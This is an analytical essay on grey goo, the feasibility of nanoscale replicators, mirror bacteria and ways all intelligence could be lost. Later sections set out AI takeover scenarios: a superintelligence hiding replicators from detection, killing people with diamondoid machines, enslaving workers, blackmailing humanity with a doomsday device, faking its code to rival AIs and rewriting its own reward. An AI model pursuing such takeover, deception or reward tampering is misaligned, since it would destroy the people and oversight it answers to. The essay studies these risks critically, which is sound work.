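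In a reply, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), Yudkowsky agreed and added that real attackers would not wait for defenders to collect them. If sentries could find replicators in a human body, the replicators might also find the sentries and hide from them. He compared Freitas's analysis to proving that the internet is secure because computers reliably reject wrong passwords. This is a fair criticism of the strategy, but it does not affect the calculations about heat and energy.

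### Air, sea and rock

Freitas also examined replicators that would grow somewhere other than on living things and destroy the biosphere indirectly.

"Grey dust" would float in the air, building itself from atmospheric gases and running on sunlight until it blocked the light that plants need. In Freitas's fastest case, one machine multiplies enough to dim the Sun by 1 per cent in just under two days, and the sky goes dark about three and a half hours later. This estimate ignores the time the dust would need to spread, so a real attack would require many release sites. Once the machines shaded one another, their growth would stop accelerating. As a defence, Freitas proposes a fleet of flying machines that would lower an extremely fine net through the whole atmosphere in about a day. Plants can survive a few days of darkness, so this might work, but only if the fleet was ready beforehand. Yudkowsky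 thought that Freitas had underestimated the dust by assuming that a single hit from ultraviolet light would disable a machine. Sturdier machines would need less shielding, so they could be smaller and copy themselves faster.

Self-replicating "grey plankton" would grow on the seabed, using methane deposits and the carbon dioxide dissolved in seawater, which together hold far more carbon than all living things. Then it would move onto land. Freitas calculates that the heat it gives off would become detectable once it weighed about 20,000 tonnes, less than a billionth of the carbon available to it.

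"Grey lichen" would be self-replicating machines that build copies of themselves from rock. Rock has plenty of silicon, aluminium and iron but very little usable energy, so the machines would depend on sunlight. Even if they covered all the land, they would take about 2.6 years to match the mass of the biosphere, and by then they would have converted roughly the top centimetre of the continents.

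### What would survive

Replicators that consumed the surface biosphere would cause human extinction, either by consuming people directly or by destroying their food supply. Burning all the world's biomass would take only about 0.5 per cent of the oxygen in the atmosphere, so the replicators would not use up the air. People in a sealed shelter might therefore survive until their food ran out, but there would be no crops or animals left outside to replace it.

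The planet itself would survive, contrary to the popular image of goo that eats the whole Earth, because ordinary rock could not power the machines. According to Freitas, natural radioactivity in rock provides less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, while his machines would need 100,000 watts or more.

Microbes deep underground would probably survive too. They live in sediments and in cracks in the rock, in some places more than three kilometres down. Some don't need sunlight because they get their energy from hydrogen formed when water reacts with rock. Freitas thought that bacteria, many of them underground, might make up nearly half of the world's biomass. In a census published in 2018, the biologist Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated the bacterial share at about 15 per cent, with most of the bacteria deep below the surface.

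Replicators would have to travel through the ground to reach these microbes, then work there with hardly any oxygen and very little fuel. When engineers inject bacteria into the ground to clean up pollution, the bacteria tend to stick to the soil and don't travel far. Machines might do better, especially if designed for drilling, but they would use a lot of energy to reach very little food.

Ecophagy would therefore end humanity and nearly all the life that people see, but probably not all biological life. If the machines later broke down, microbes from below the surface might recolonise it, as long as it was still habitable.

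### Accident and intent

Drexler imagined grey goo as a laboratory accident in 1986, and many people still do. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued that useful nanotechnology would not involve anything that could escape. They proposed nanofactories, desktop machines whose tiny tools stay in fixed positions and pass parts along conveyor belts. A nanofactory could make the parts for another nanofactory, but its tools could not move about, live off natural materials or evolve. In a newspaper article that year, *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler wrote that manufacturing is simpler and more efficient without self-replication, and complained that fear of runaway machines had distracted people from issues such as strategic competition.

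This is a good argument against an accident, because a free-living replicator would have to find and digest thousands of kinds of natural material while surviving weather and sunlight, and a factory machine needs none of those abilities. Freitas had also thought such replicators highly unlikely to arise solely by accident. He saw a nearer danger in simpler machines, such as ones that consume only tyre rubber and the tar in roads. Those could do great damage to transport, but the world's asphalt weighs less than 1 per cent as much as its living things.

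Someone could still build a free-living replicator on purpose. Phoenix and Drexler wanted governments to prohibit this, but they thought there would be little incentive to try, because other weapons would be easier to make and more useful. Yudkowsky had similarly expected nanotechnology to produce better fighter jets and mass-produced nuclear weapons first. Armies want weapons they can aim, but some people write computer viruses for no military purpose, and a prohibition would not stop someone who wanted to kill everyone.

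Freitas and Merkle argue that trying to ban research would make matters worse, because the ban would fail and would mainly slow down the responsible groups working on defences. They think a defence is feasible but would take significant effort. Joy feared that a shield of tiny machines might develop something like an autoimmune disease and attack the biosphere it was supposed to protect.

### An intelligent attacker

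The limits on heat and energy would apply whoever directed the replicators, but Freitas's optimism also depends on defenders who notice an attack and can respond. If a superintelligence had already taken control of the satellites and factories, 20 months of warning would be of little use, because people might have no means of stopping the attack.

An intelligent attacker could also hide better than a mindless one, by placing replicators at a million sites in advance and keeping each group too small to show up as a hot spot. Freitas considered a related strategy he called "Build/Destroy", in which the machines multiply secretly, then stop copying themselves and use all their energy to destroy living tissue. He thought defenders would lose most of their advantages once the destruction began.

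Killing people this way would require far fewer machines than eating the biosphere. Freitas estimates that about 40 grams of machines inside a human body could kill the person in one second, while a single milligram would need about 60 years. Forty grams for each of 8.3 billion people comes to about 330,000 tonnes. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, building that many machines would release about as much heat as the world's energy use does in half an hour, which is too little for climate scientists to notice. The heat limit therefore protects the biosphere much more than it protects people, who would need another way to detect the machines before the attack.

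A superintelligence that killed everyone might have little reason to consume the rest of life. The energy in the plants on a piece of land equals about ten days of the sunshine that falls on it, and carbonate rocks contain roughly ten thousand times as much carbon as living things do. If the machine needed resources, it would do better to build solar panels, though it might clear forests to make room for them or overheat the planet with its industry. Free-living replicators could also threaten the machine. Freitas lists the insulation on electrical wiring among the materials that simple ones might eat, so a superintelligence would have to be sure that any it released would not eat its own cables.

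## Whether self-replicating nanomachines can be built

Calculations of how fast grey goo could spread assume that somebody has already built it. Bacteria take in raw materials and copy themselves, so no law of physics forbids microscopic replicators in general. The dispute is about machines like those Drexler described, which would assemble their parts mechanically and use materials much tougher than living tissue. To consume the biosphere, they would also have to survive outdoors on whatever they found.

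### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Chemists usually let molecules collide at random in a liquid or gas, and control the result by choosing molecules that will join in the right place. In positional chemistry, also called mechanosynthesis, a machine holds a reactive molecule and presses it against a chosen spot. A new bond has to form there, the bond to the machine has to break, and the neighbouring atoms have to stay where they are. An assembler would need to do this millions of times with hardly any mistakes. Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing* quotes Drexler's very broad original claim that assemblers could bond atoms "in virtually any stable pattern".

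In 2001 the chemist Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, argued in Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* that self-replicating nanorobots would never arrive. An atom's bonds depend on all the atoms around it, so Smalley reasoned that a robot placing one atom would have to control its neighbours too, with an arm for each. The arms would also be made of atoms, and they would not all fit into a space about a nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) across. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which the atom would bond to the arm carrying it, so the robot often couldn't release it in the right place.

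Drexler replied in an open letter, the first in the exchange published in Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. He wrote that assemblers would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms already hold one another in place. Enzymes speed up particular reactions in this way, and ribosomes, which make a cell's proteins, link amino acids in a set order, both without a separate finger to hold each atom.

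This is a good answer to the fat fingers problem, and Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But he asked how a nanobot would get its enzymes and replace damaged ones. He also argued that enzymes work only in water, and that biology can't make steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and mechanical arms would bring molecules together in a dry environment, perhaps a million times a second. Smalley thought a robot arm would certainly cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one. He compared it to trying to make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He expected the list of reactions that worked reliably to be very short.

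Neither Drexler nor Smalley proved his case. Drexler relied on living cells to show that molecular machines are possible, then described machines that work quite differently from cells. He did not give a tested set of reactions that could build a whole assembler. Smalley did not show that precise chemistry needs water, and chemists carry out many controlled reactions without it. In a letter the following year, reprinted in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler said that no scientist he knew of would endorse Smalley's claim about water. Freitas and Merkle point out that Smalley's objections are about mechanosynthesis, not self-replication. A machine that could build any structure precisely would face no further chemical obstacle to building a copy of itself.

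### The review of 2006

The US Congress asked the National Research Council, which advised the government on science, whether molecules that assemble themselves could be useful in manufacturing. The council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) concluded that they could. It also considered Drexler's more ambitious proposals, but found them difficult to evaluate because nobody had demonstrated many of the main ideas in an experiment. The report accepted that Drexler's arguments used established science, but concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of the machines he proposed.

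The committee compared the proposals with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space rockets and with modern plans for a space elevator. Rockets reached space about four decades after Tsiolkovsky's study, but nobody has built a space elevator. The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. This was sensible, because more calculations would not have settled the argument between Drexler and Smalley.

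### Eighteen atoms of carbon

Some of those demonstrations came in 2026 from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. Freitas and Merkle are among the co-authors, according to Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally maps a surface by moving a sharp tip over it and measuring a tiny electric current. In the company's inverted version, tall molecules standing on a surface take the place of the tip, and the company builds on a flat silicon chip above them. Somewhereville's *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which the team used these molecules to remove chosen hydrogen atoms from the chip.

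In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) then added atoms. Each molecular tool carried a pair of carbon atoms. The researchers lowered the chip towards the tool in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre, taking an image after each step. When the carbon touched a prepared spot, it bonded to the silicon, and it usually came off the tool as they pulled the chip back. The largest pattern was an X made of nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms.

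The team also joined new carbon to carbon already on the chip. One structure of eight carbon atoms took four steps, which succeeded in 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent of attempts. The chance of all four succeeding was therefore about 70 per cent.

*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the same company, shows how much the details matter. When the team tried to place carbon on bare, unprepared silicon, the tool left its carbon behind in only 54 per cent of attempts. They then replaced one germanium atom in the tool with carbon and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom from the chip in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at −196 °C, and the team used it to remove about ten atoms in sequence.

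These results are strong evidence against Smalley's "never". The sticky fingers problem depends on which bond breaks first, and chemists can influence that by redesigning the tool. Smalley was right that pressing molecules together is not enough, since the reactions needed a specially designed tool and, for adding carbon, a carefully prepared site. Only a few reactions have worked so far.

The results themselves warrant caution because everyone who wrote the companion paper is or was affiliated with the company, which hopes to sell the technology and has filed patents, and because the underlying data are not public. Future Timeline (2026) reported in June that the work had not yet been peer reviewed and that practical applications were a distant goal.

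The experiments are far from producing a replicator. A machine placing two atoms at a time would need 35 million placements to copy Freitas's smallest design.

| | Carbon placement in 2026 | Freitas's smallest replicator | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms in one structure | 18 | 70 million | 4 million times |
| Failed placements | 1 in 15 | 1 in 50 million | 3 million times |
| Time to place 70 million atoms | 67 years | 100 seconds | 20 million times |
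| Conditions | Vacuum at −269 °C | Outdoors | |

The failure rate in the third column would give an even chance of a perfect copy. The 67-year estimate is based on a rate of one pair a minute, day and night, which is optimistic because the method takes an image after every small movement. At the 2026 failure rate, a copy would contain more than two million mistakes.

A real machine might tolerate some mistakes or correct them, as Blue and colleagues did when they removed a misplaced silicon atom. The machine might also use many arms at once, or start with larger ready-made parts. Engineers have closed gaps of this size before. The first commercial microprocessor, in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and by 2022 the largest chips had more than 100 billion, though that took half a century and an enormous industry.

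Some of the gap can't be expressed as a ratio. The structures on the chip have no moving parts, and the microscope that made them is vastly larger than they are. Chemists supply the molecular tools, each of which delivers one pair of carbon atoms. A free-living replicator would have to make its own tools from soil, leaves or air, find energy and carry the instructions for all of this. No experiment has shown a machine using mechanosynthesis to do any of these things.

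### Machines made of DNA and protein

Other researchers build with DNA and proteins. In DNA origami, they mix strands of DNA whose sequences make them fold into a planned shape, such as a box or a hinge. Brevix's *MNT Weekly Delta* (2026), an unsigned news digest about the field, mentions design rules for faster folding and a computer method for planning larger structures. Other groups design proteins that don't exist in nature. David Baker won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

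These methods can produce trillions of copies of a structure at once, which a microscope can't do. But the structures generally work only in water, and most are made of soft materials. People also have to supply the strands or proteins, so the structures can't reproduce by themselves outdoors.

A living cell gives some idea of how much machinery reproduction takes. In 2016, a team led by the geneticist Craig Venter made a bacterium with 473 genes, fewer than any natural organism that can grow on its own in a laboratory. It still needed a rich broth of nutrients, and the team had to put its genome into an existing cell to start it. An ordinary gut bacterium contains roughly 100 billion atoms, more than a thousand times as many as Freitas's replicator. A mechanical design could be more compact than a cell, but Freitas may also have left out things a working replicator would need.

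### Nanotechnology designed by a superintelligence

Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could skip most of this slow development. In a scenario he described in 2022, it designs proteins, pays a commercial laboratory to make them, and persuades someone who doesn't know their purpose to mix them. The proteins form a simple factory that builds tougher machines, which he calls "diamondoid bacteria". These would be made of diamond-like material, copy themselves using sunlight and elements in the air, spread around the world, and kill everyone at once. He offers this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, and expects a real one to find something better.

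The first stage is the most plausible. Cells already use proteins to build complicated things, and AI has greatly improved the prediction and design of protein shapes. In the difficult stage, soft machines working in water have to build hard machines that work without it. Organisms make shells, bone and a kind of glass, but none is known to make diamond, and nobody has built a protein machine that can place atoms in a diamond-like structure.

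The pseudonymous writer titotal (2023), a computational physicist who runs simulations at this scale, argued in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* that the scenario rests on untested chemistry and that making it work would take long experimental effort, even for an AI. The writer does not claim to be a specialist in the subject and consulted Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, about the experiments. The critique concerns only this route to extinction, not the danger from AI in general.

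The 2026 experiments weaken the first part of titotal's objection, because the company has now tested some of the chemistry, though on silicon instead of diamond. They strengthen the second part, because the team had to do the experiment to find out whether the carbon would come off the tool. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the carbon's bond to the tool was slightly stronger than its bond to the silicon (5.20 against 5.14 electronvolts). Someone who relied on those numbers alone might have expected the carbon to stay on the tool, but it usually came off.

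A superintelligence might calculate such things much better than people can. The equations that govern atoms are well known, but solving them exactly takes so much more computation as particles are added that everyone uses approximations. AlphaFold avoided much of this difficulty by learning from known protein structures. No comparable collection exists for mechanosynthesis, and the two papers on carbon and silicon report only hundreds of attempts.

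The time needed therefore depends on how many experiments must wait for earlier results. Suppose each round of ordering proteins, mixing them and examining the product takes a week. A thousand successive rounds would take 19 years, but 50 would take about a year, even with a hundred experiments in each round. Nobody knows how many rounds would be needed. In my view, the claim that a superintelligence would need only one or two has very little support, because it requires a chain of new inventions to work almost perfectly the first time. The claim that it could succeed over several years, with its own laboratories, is much harder to dismiss.

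### Why bacteria have not eaten the world

Bacteria prove that replicators can exist and that replication alone doesn't lead to grey goo. If a gut bacterium kept dividing at full speed, its descendants, like Drexler's replicators, would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. In practice bacteria run out of food, poison themselves with their waste or lose out to other microbes. Single-celled predators eat them, and viruses kill a substantial share of the bacteria in the sea every day.

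Evolution has produced replicators for more than three billion years, and none has consumed everything else. This gives some reason for optimism about artificial replicators, which would face some of the same limits, especially the shortage of food and energy. But evolution works through small changes, each of which has to leave a living organism, so it can't easily reach designs that require many changes at once, such as mirror life or a machine made of diamond. Mirror life does not depend on mechanosynthesis.

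### Mirror life

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. Mirror life would reverse both, along with life's other handed molecules. No such organism exists, and evolution could not produce one from existing life because all the molecules would have to reverse at once.

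Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*, December 2024) that mirror bacteria could cause unprecedented and irreversible harm. The 38 authors included two Nobel laureates, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. Most of the authors had been sceptical of the danger before they examined it.

Their main concern is that immune systems might fail to detect mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shapes of their molecules, and a mirror-image molecule may not fit, much as a left hand does not fit a right-handed glove. In experiments, mirror proteins were hard to cut into the pieces that parts of the immune system need to recognise, and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Bacteria regularly get into the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and a healthy immune system normally clears them. If it failed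 to respond to mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed their host. Plants and other animals might be vulnerable for similar reasons.

Mirror bacteria might also escape some of the limits on ordinary bacteria. The viruses that infect bacteria could not infect them, many predators might be unable to eat them, and most antibiotics that competing microbes produce might not work against them. Adamala and colleagues say they cannot rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. People might protect themselves or a few crops, but they could not treat every forest and ocean.

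Food is the limit most likely to still apply to mirror bacteria. They would be at a disadvantage against ordinary microbes because many natural nutrients have the wrong handedness for them. Other nutrients have no handedness, and Adamala and colleagues think these are common enough for mirror bacteria to grow in many environments. It is uncertain how well they would compete there and how completely immune defences would fail against them. Some defences, such as stomach acid and fever, don't rely on recognising the shape of a molecule. Making and releasing a mirror bacterium to find out would be unsafe, so the evidence has to come from studying separate mirror molecules and from what biologists know about ordinary infections.

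The ability to create mirror life is probably at least a decade away and would require large investments, according to the *Science* article. In Think Global Health, some of the same scientists give a range of 10 to 30 years. Advances in AI might shorten that time, and Amodei cites the warning about mirror life in his 2026 essay on the dangers of AI.

Adamala and colleagues recommend that nobody create mirror organisms, even ones designed to survive only in a laboratory, unless strong evidence shows that they would be safe. They ask governments not to permit research with that goal and funders not to pay for it. They want research on individual mirror molecules to continue, because these could make long-lasting medicines, since the body breaks them down slowly. It is therefore difficult to decide which research to ban, as a broad ban could hold back new drugs and a narrow one might come into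 force only when very little work remained to create a mirror organism.

The scientists planned a series of meetings for 2025 to examine their findings and discuss what to do. *Planetary Protection & Biosafety* lists the University of Manchester and the National University of Singapore among the hosts. Also in 2025, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror life. The recommendation has no legal force, so its effect depends on whether governments, funders and scientists choose to follow it. The work should be easier to stop early than later, because no company yet makes money from mirror organisms and the expected benefits are small.

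Even the worst case would not end biological life as defined here, because mirror bacteria would themselves be alive. Some ordinary microbes would very probably survive too. Humans might not survive, especially if crops also failed, although the *Science* article does not predict human extinction.

### Which kinds of replacement are possible

It is clearly physically possible for machines to replace humanity without nanotechnology. Factories already make the parts for other factories, with people doing the work that machines can't yet do. If robots took over all of that work, the industrial economy as a whole would be a replicator, though a large and slow one that needed mines and power stations. Mirror bacteria are also physically and chemically possible, but it is uncertain how much harm they would do and whether anyone will make them.

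Desktop nanofactories of the kind Drexler later preferred are unproven. They violate no known physical law, and the experiments of 2026 make their basic chemistry more plausible than it was when the National Research Council examined it. A free-living replicator made of diamond-like material is also unproven and would be much harder to build, because it would also have to feed itself and survive outdoors. It would still be subject to the limits on heat and energy.

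The least supported scenarios are accidental grey goo, which even Freitas thought highly unlikely, and a superintelligence that designs diamondoid replicators and releases them within days. To work that fast, the superintelligence would have to do without nearly all the experiments that researchers have so far needed to place 18 atoms.

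## How all intelligence could be lost

If a superintelligence killed every human, at least its own mind would remain. For all intelligence to be lost, something would also have to destroy the machine, every copy of it and anything it had sent into space. One premise of the usual argument that a superintelligence would kill everyone is that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to keep itself running. That premise makes the loss of all intelligence harder to imagine, because a machine that had planned humanity's defeat would presumably have planned its own survival too.

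Copies would make a machine intelligence much more likely to survive. Suppose it ran from ten separate bases, each with an even chance of failing permanently within a thousand years. If the failures were independent, the chance of losing all ten would be 1 in 1,024, and any base that survived could rebuild the others. With 20 bases, the chance of losing them all would be about one in a million. But copies don't protect against a fault they all share, or against a disaster that reaches all of them.

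A few goals also give a machine no lasting reason to survive. A machine whose goal was to prevent all suffering might destroy every creature that can feel, and then destroy itself if it thought it could suffer too. Even that machine might leave something behind to stop life from evolving again, and anything able to do that for billions of years would probably have to be intelligent.

Most writing about AI catastrophe goes no further than human extinction. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) sorts the dangers by how advanced the AI is, and includes ways it might fail after taking over the world.

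### Machines that cannot keep themselves running

A self-sufficient machine economy is a group of machines that can replace everything in it that wears out, including its own factories, without human labour. It would need:

- mines, refineries and transport between them
- power stations and a grid, with spare transformers and cables
- chip factories, and the equipment and very pure chemicals they use
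- factories for motors, bearings, sensors and the other parts of robots
- robots that can repair faults nobody has planned for
- the knowledge to run all of this, including tricks that technicians have never written down

To keep running without people, machines would have to make all of their own parts. A 1980 NASA study estimated that a self-copying factory on the Moon could make 90 to 96 per cent of its own parts. People would have to send the rest from Earth, mainly light items that are hard to make, such as electronics. Chips have become much harder to make since then. The machine that prints the finest patterns on them has about 100,000 parts, and only the Dutch company ASML builds it.

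A superintelligence that killed everyone before it could make chips would not necessarily stop at once. If it had 10 million chips and a fifth of those still working failed each year, about a million would be left after ten years and about 12,000 after thirty. If it could run on a few thousand chips, it would have decades to build a chip factory, provided it had enough robots. Electricity would be more urgent, because power stations that burn fuel would soon run out of it without deliveries. Solar panels could keep a small data centre going for much longer.

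A machine that planned ahead would keep people alive until it could do without them. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that it might enslave some of them to build what it needed. It would lose its own means of support only if it acted too soon, which they think competition might make it do. They guess that about 100 teams are trying to build human-level AI and that all would succeed within two years of one another, leaving about seven days between one success and the next. A new AI would then have very little time to stop its rivals, and might cause a global catastrophe because nothing less drastic would work fast enough. These numbers are rough, but a machine in a race could well take risks that it would otherwise avoid.

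Some humans might still be alive when the machine's power failed, so whatever it released would have to keep killing without supervision. Mirror bacteria might do that, and so might the powerful greenhouse gases that worried RAND. One such gas, carbon tetrafluoride, stays in the air for about 50,000 years. The machine would have to be able to start something that no human could survive, yet overlook its own need for human workers. That is possible for a machine that is brilliant at some things and poor at others, but it doesn't fit the usual picture of a superintelligence.

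### Simple machines that outlast clever ones

Mindless replicators that consumed the biosphere would kill people, but a data centre contains little that they could consume. They might still shut it down by damaging its wiring or killing the people who maintained it. A self-sufficient superintelligence would be much harder to destroy, because it could build defences or move into space. The argument about wanting to survive applies to it, though not to the replicators, which have no goals. Replicators are therefore more likely to end all intelligence if someone releases them before a self-sufficient superintelligence exists.

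In the Polish writer Stanisław Lem's novel *The Invincible* (1964), robots left on a distant planet evolve for millions of years, and swarms of tiny metal insects that can barely think alone outcompete the rest. Turchin and Denkenberger cite the book when they consider what robots might do if the AI that controlled them stopped working. But machines can evolve only if they pass on copying errors, and designers could prevent nearly all such errors by having each machine check its copy against the original.

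Competition could also favour simpler machines without any accident. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argued that uploaded minds and AIs might have to compete with rivals that did without humour, play and anything else that had no economic use. In one of his scenarios, the winners are intelligent but not conscious. Competition would eliminate all intelligence only if thinking itself became a waste of energy.

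A young sea squirt swims and has a simple brain, but once it attaches itself to a rock for life, it digests most of that brain. Similarly, a factory in a place where nothing ever changed might do just as well with fixed routines, and could use the energy it saved to grow faster than a factory that planned.

But simple organisms have flourished for billions of years without eliminating those that think. Sea squirts thrive fixed to rocks, and octopuses still thrive by hunting. For all intelligence to disappear, thinking would have to be a disadvantage everywhere, and a single machine that could still think might find a weakness in its neighbours' routines. Competition could still eliminate intelligence despite the argument about survival, because every thinking machine could want to survive and still lose ground to rivals that need fewer resources. Bostrom proposed preventing this with a "singleton",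 one authority strong enough to restrain competition worldwide. A superintelligence that had defeated all its rivals would already be one, so the danger arises only if many machines share power.

### Machines that stop themselves

A machine trained by reward receives a number that records how well it is doing. Its developers want the number to rise when the machine does something useful, but a machine that could rewrite its own software might set the number to the maximum instead. If it had already killed everyone and then stopped pursuing any other goal, it would do nothing more until its power failed.

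A small version of this happened in Eurisko, a program the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. Eurisko invented rules of thumb and scored them by usefulness. One rule raised its own score by finding other rules with high scores and adding its name to the list of their discoverers. Turchin and Denkenberger write that a rule that copied itself "killed" the program, but Lenat dealt with such problems by protecting part of the code from changes.

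A superintelligence that gave itself reward might still try to survive, since it would need electricity and protection from anyone who might switch it off to keep its reward high. It might also build larger and larger memories to store a bigger reward number. Much would depend on how far ahead it looked. If the value it placed on reward halved with each day of delay, reward 30 days away would count for less than a billionth of today's, so it would make no effort to prevent a power failure due next month. By the time the failure mattered to it, it might be too late to make the spare parts. But a machine that short-sighted would have had trouble taking over the world, which would probably take more than a few days of preparation. It would have to become short-sighted afterwards, perhaps through a mistake in rewriting itself.

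Turchin and Denkenberger also describe "philosophical landmines", ideas that might make a machine stop acting. It might notice that no fact about the world proves that its goal is worth pursuing, and conclude that the goal is arbitrary. Or it might decide that the universe is infinite and already contains infinite happiness. Adding any finite amount would leave the total unchanged, so a machine that cared only about the total would have no reason to do anything.

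People have worried about such questions for centuries and carried on with their lives, but they have hunger and habit to keep them going. A machine built to act only on conclusions it could justify might have nothing similar. However, it would probably encounter these ideas early, since philosophers have written so much about them, and its developers could fix the problem while they were still alive. An idea that only a much more intelligent machine could have would be a greater danger.

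Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no single method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Turchin and Denkenberger infer that nobody could predict whether or when an AI would halt. That doesn't follow from Turing's proof, because engineers can often show that a particular program will keep running. They can also set up a second computer to restart the first whenever it stops. This would deal with most faults, but if the AI stopped because of a conclusion it had reached, it might reach the same conclusion after restarting and stop again.

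A shared flaw of this kind is the clearest case in which copies would not save a machine. Even so, Turchin and Denkenberger think an AI is unlikely to halt so late in its development. A superintelligence could reduce the risk further by keeping several versions of itself that reason in different ways.

### War between machines

If several AIs became powerful at about the same time, they might fight. Even if they wanted to survive, two AIs that each feared a surprise attack would both have a reason to strike first. They would probably attack power stations and chip factories, and each might destroy the other's ability to keep running. The danger would be greatest while people and machines still relied on the same power grid.

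A machine might also build a doomsday device, a weapon that would destroy everyone if anyone attacked its owner. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn discussed the idea in 1960, and Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that a young AI might use such a device to blackmail humanity. To deter another AI, the device would have to destroy machines as well as people. The owner would build it to protect itself, but a false alarm could set it off and end all intelligence.

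Wars rarely kill everyone on both sides, however, and machines could survive them more easily than people. An AI could bury a copy of itself under a mountain or launch one into space. A program in storage can't think, so the copy would need some way of starting up again, but a solar panel and a few robots might be enough. Machines might also avoid war. Researchers at MIRI have suggested that two AIs could show each other their code and agree on a joint goal, though Turchin and Denkenberger point out that an AI could fake the code it showed. War could destroy both sides if it came early, but would be much less likely to once either had reached other planets.

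### The decay of empty space

Copies on other planets would not protect a machine from vacuum decay. The Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass, has the same strength throughout empty space. Calculations based on the measured masses of two particles, the Higgs boson and the top quark, suggest that the field may have another possible strength at which space would contain less energy. If so, the universe is like a ball resting in a hollow on a hillside, with a valley further down. If even a tiny region of space crossed into the lower-energy state, it would grow at nearly the speed of light and convert everything it reached. In 1980 the physicists Sidney Coleman and Frank De Luccia calculated that the inside of such a region would probably collapse almost immediately. Chemistry as we know it, which both people and machines depend on, would be impossible there.

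This decay is extremely unlikely to happen by itself. In 2018 the physicists Anders Andreassen, William Frost and Matthew Schwartz estimated that the present state would last for about 10¹³⁹ years, although the figure is very uncertain. A superintelligence would have to set off the decay with an experiment, and violent natural collisions have not done so. The most energetic cosmic ray on record carried about 3 × 10²⁰ electronvolts. When such a particle hits a proton at rest, about 7.5 × 10¹⁴ electronvolts are available to create new particles, more than 50 times as much as in the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful accelerator ever built. A superintelligence might build a machine that reached far higher energies, but energy alone might not be enough, because the field would have to change over a whole region at once.

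A machine that wanted to survive would avoid any experiment that it knew could trigger vacuum decay. It could still trigger the decay by mistake, and a machine whose goal was to end all suffering might do so on purpose. Vacuum decay would be the most complete way to lose all intelligence, but it may be physically impossible, and nobody has found a way to trigger it.

### The Great Filter

If technological civilisations usually destroyed both themselves and their machines, that might explain why astronomers have found no sign of anyone else. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where all the aliens were. The galaxy contains at least 100 billion stars, many of them much older than the Sun, so other civilisations have had plenty of time to arrive. *Where Are They?* (Bostrom, 2008) estimates that self-copying probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach every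 planet in the galaxy within a couple of million years. At a hundredth of the speed of light, they might take 20 million years, which is still a small fraction of the age of the Earth.

*The Great Filter*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), lists nine steps from a suitable star to a civilisation that spreads visibly across the universe, including the first molecules that copy themselves, complex cells, sexual reproduction and animals that use tools. Humanity has reached the eighth step, and the ninth is the expansion. Since nobody seems to have completed all nine, at least one must be extremely improbable. Hanson calls whatever stops the process the Great Filter. If the improbable step is in the past, humanity has already been lucky, but if it lies between now and the expansion, humanity will probably fail too.

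How quickly life passed the earlier steps is poor evidence of how hard they were. Hanson imagines someone with an hour to open five locks by trial and error. Without a time limit, the locks would take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare cases where all five open within the hour, the last three take about 12, 14 and 14 minutes on average, although the last is 100 times as hard as the third. Observers on a planet where every step succeeded would likewise find that none of the hard steps had taken very long. Major changes in the fossil record are spaced roughly evenly, which is consistent with several of them having been very unlikely.

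A superintelligence that killed its makers would not be a Great Filter if it then spread through space. Hanson expects machines to be good colonists. He doubts that probes sent to destroy other life would leave no trace, because they would do better to settle wherever they went, building more probes and denying resources to competitors. Human extinction would therefore look different from the loss of all intelligence to a distant observer.

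| What usually happens to a civilisation | Could it explain the silence? |
|---|---|
| Machines kill their makers and spread | No, because their industry would be visible |
| Machines kill their makers and stay at home | Only if almost none ever leave |
| All intelligence is lost before anything spreads | Yes, if it happens almost every time |
| Mindless replicators spread between stars | Probably not, because they would visibly change what they consumed |
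| An experiment causes vacuum decay | Yes, though the bubble would also destroy its neighbours |

A vacuum decay bubble would travel at nearly the speed of light, so it would arrive with almost no warning. The Earth's survival is fairly weak evidence against such bubbles, because nobody would survive one to observe it. In 2005 the physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom got around this problem by considering when the Earth formed. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, before a bubble reached them. The Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang, and from this late date they calculated that such a disaster almost certainly strikes a given place less than about once in a billion years.

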